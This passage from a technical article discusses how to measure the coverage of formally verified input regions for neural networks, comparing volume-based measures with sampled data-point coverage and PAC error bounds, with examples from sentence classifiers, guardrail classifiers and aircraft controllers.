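The 38.47 percent figure is for all the cubes of radius 0.05, whether or not a verifier could prove anything about them. Marabou verified only 1.79 percent of these cubes, or about 52 of 2,890. If each cube contained only reworded versions of its own question, the verified cubes would hold at most 1.8 percent of the reworded sentences. A cube can also contain versions of other questions, so the true share could be higher, but the table shows only that it is at most 38.47 percent.

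At radius 0.005, the verifier succeeded on most cubes, but together the cubes contain only 2,821 reworded sentences, fewer than one per cube. Even a single typing error usually moves a sentence out of a cube this small. Casadio and colleagues conclude that a verified share close to 100 percent can be "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

The conflict was less severe for the medical questions. Cubes of radius 0.05 contained 28.49 percent of the 11,209 reworded sentences. Marabou verified 37.96 percent of the cubes, and 62.57 percent after robust training. At radius 0.005, the cubes contained 10 reworded sentences.

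Boxes of this kind are now a benchmark in the annual verifier competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, but the competition's score doesn't measure how many sentences the verified boxes contain.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen the prompts users send to a chatbot. The paper verifies only the classifier's last step, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal representation of the prompt and flags the prompt as harmful if the sum exceeds a threshold. The lowest sum in a box is easy to find because it occurs at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If the sum at this corner exceeds the threshold, the whole box is verified.

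For a classifier based on the language model GPT-2, a single box around known harmful prompts contained 83 percent of 100 harmful prompts that Kezins and colleagues had held back. For one based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, such a box contained 23 percent. But all the single boxes they tried also contained points that the classifier would let through, so none of them was a verified region, and verified boxes covered none of the harmful prompts.

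### Counting fresh data points

The probability that a new input from the network's normal use falls in the verified region is a more useful measure than volume. One can estimate it by taking a random sample of new inputs and counting those that lie in at least one verified ball. If 300 of 1,000 do, the region covers about 30 percent of such inputs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points.

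This measure needs only the containment test from the Karp–Luby–Madras method. An input that lies in five balls counts once, so the measure handles overlap correctly without calculating any volumes. The number of inputs required doesn't depend on the dimension or the number of balls. Comparing 1,000 images with 60,000 cubes in 784 dimensions takes at most 5 × 10^10 operations, or under a minute at a billion operations per second. The new inputs also don't need correct labels, which are often expensive to obtain.

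The sample used to measure coverage must be independent of the inputs used to build the region. In a 2022 study, Casadio and colleagues fitted a trimmed and rotated box to the training questions. It contained 79.69 percent of them, but only 39.46 percent of the robot questions in the test set. Four smaller boxes contained all the training questions but only 36.52 percent of the test questions. The verifier failed on all of these boxes, so the figures do not measure the coverage of a verified region, but they show how much measuring on the data used to build the boxes can overstate coverage.

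The figures from 2024 have a milder version of this problem, because the 144,500 reworded sentences are all versions of the questions at the centres of the cubes. A new user's question may be much further from every centre. Each original question also has 50 versions, so the sentences carry less information than 144,500 independent ones. The usual formula gives the 38.47 percent a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points, but the margin would be closer to 1.8 points if all 50 versions of a question tended to fall inside or outside the cubes together.

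For image classifiers, this measure will often be close to zero as well. A new handwritten digit almost never lies in a cube of radius 0.1 around another image, unless the two are near-duplicates. The usual evaluation instead runs the verifier on a new cube around each test image. If the verifier succeeds on 900 of 1,000 random images, then about 90 percent of such images, give or take 2 percentage points, have a verifiable cube around them. This result describes all inputs on which the verifier would succeed, and the union of an existing list of cubes is only a tiny part of that set.

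### Using coverage to bound the error rate

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, propose using the probability of a verified region to improve estimates of a network's error rate. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC bound limits the true error rate, which is the probability of a mistake on a new input. For a network chosen independently of the m test inputs, the simplest bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

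true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With 5 errors on 100 test inputs and δ = 5 percent, the true error rate is at most 5 + 12.2 = 17.2 percent. Halving the margin of 12.2 points takes four times as many test inputs.

Now suppose the network makes no mistakes in a verified region, and a new input falls into this region with probability p. All mistakes then come from inputs outside the region. Walker and Lomuscio calculate that in the example with 100 test inputs, a region with p = 0.21 halves the probability that the bound fails, from 5 to 2.5 percent.

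This calculation seems too optimistic. For a given true error rate, a test sample is just as likely to contain misleadingly few mistakes whether the mistakes are spread over all inputs or confined to some of them. Walker and Lomuscio replace the error rate on all test inputs with the higher rate on those outside the region, but still compare it with the true error rate over all inputs.

A safer method is to apply the simple bound only to the test inputs outside the region and multiply the result by 1 − p. This reduces the margin by a factor of about √(1 − p). If 79 of the 100 test inputs, including all 5 errors, lie outside the region, the limit on the true error rate falls from 17.2 to 15.9 percent. Adding 27 test inputs would lower it by about the same amount. To halve the margin, p would have to be 0.75.

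Either way, the method requires knowing p. Walker and Lomuscio treat it as known in their main results, but in an appendix they show how to estimate it from a separate random sample. They use the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. If 300 of 1,000 sampled inputs fall in the region, p is at least about 27.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. The chance that this estimate is wrong adds to the chance that the bound itself fails. Walker and Lomuscio don't test the method on a real verified region, and for cubes around images p would usually be too small for the method to help.

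The region must also be independent of the test inputs, so the balls can't be centred on them. The network's answer must be correct throughout the region too, but a verifier only proves that the answer stays the same. Correctness can fail when the inputs are sentences. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If its embedding lies in a cube verified for robot questions, the classifier will misclassify it.

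### What volume can do better

Unlike coverage of data points, volume doesn't depend on which data someone collects, so it is useful for comparing regions in the same space. The cubes of radius 0.05 and the word-change boxes of Casadio and colleagues have almost the same average volume, 1.00 × 10^-30 and 1.28 × 10^-30. But the boxes contain more of the reworded sentences, and Marabou verified over six times as large a share of the boxes as of the cubes. Size alone is unlikely to explain the higher verified share, because the boxes are slightly larger and larger regions are normally harder to verify. The comparison suggests that the shape of the boxes matters, although the boxes have an advantage in coverage because they were built from kinds of word changes that also appear in the reworded sentences.

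A region's share of the volume is also meaningful for many controllers with few inputs. Flinkow and colleagues point out that a controller's inputs, unlike pixels, have a physical meaning. For example, the requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance network set ranges for speeds, distances and angles. Nearly every point in these ranges could occur in flight, including rare emergencies that a sample of normal flights would miss. Marzari and colleagues divided the input space of a network of this type into boxes, and the safe share was 97.5 percent. That share is therefore much easier to interpret than the 10^-543 for images.

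Even then, the share depends on the scale used for the inputs. Suppose the distance to another aircraft can be anything from 10 metres to 60 kilometres. Distances below one kilometre, where mistakes are most dangerous, make up less than 2 percent of this range on a linear scale but 53 percent on a logarithmic scale. A controller verified only for distances above one kilometre would have a verified share of 98 percent on the linear scale and 47 percent on the logarithmic scale.

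Coverage of data points doesn't depend on the scale, but it can change completely if the inputs come from a different source. It also gives little information about safety against an attacker who chooses the inputs. If the attacker can change each coordinate of a normal input by up to ρ, one can count only the inputs that lie in a verified cube after its radius is reduced by ρ, since no such change can move them out of the original cube. If the attacker can choose any input, neither measure guarantees safety, because the attacker needs only one unsafe point outside the verified region.
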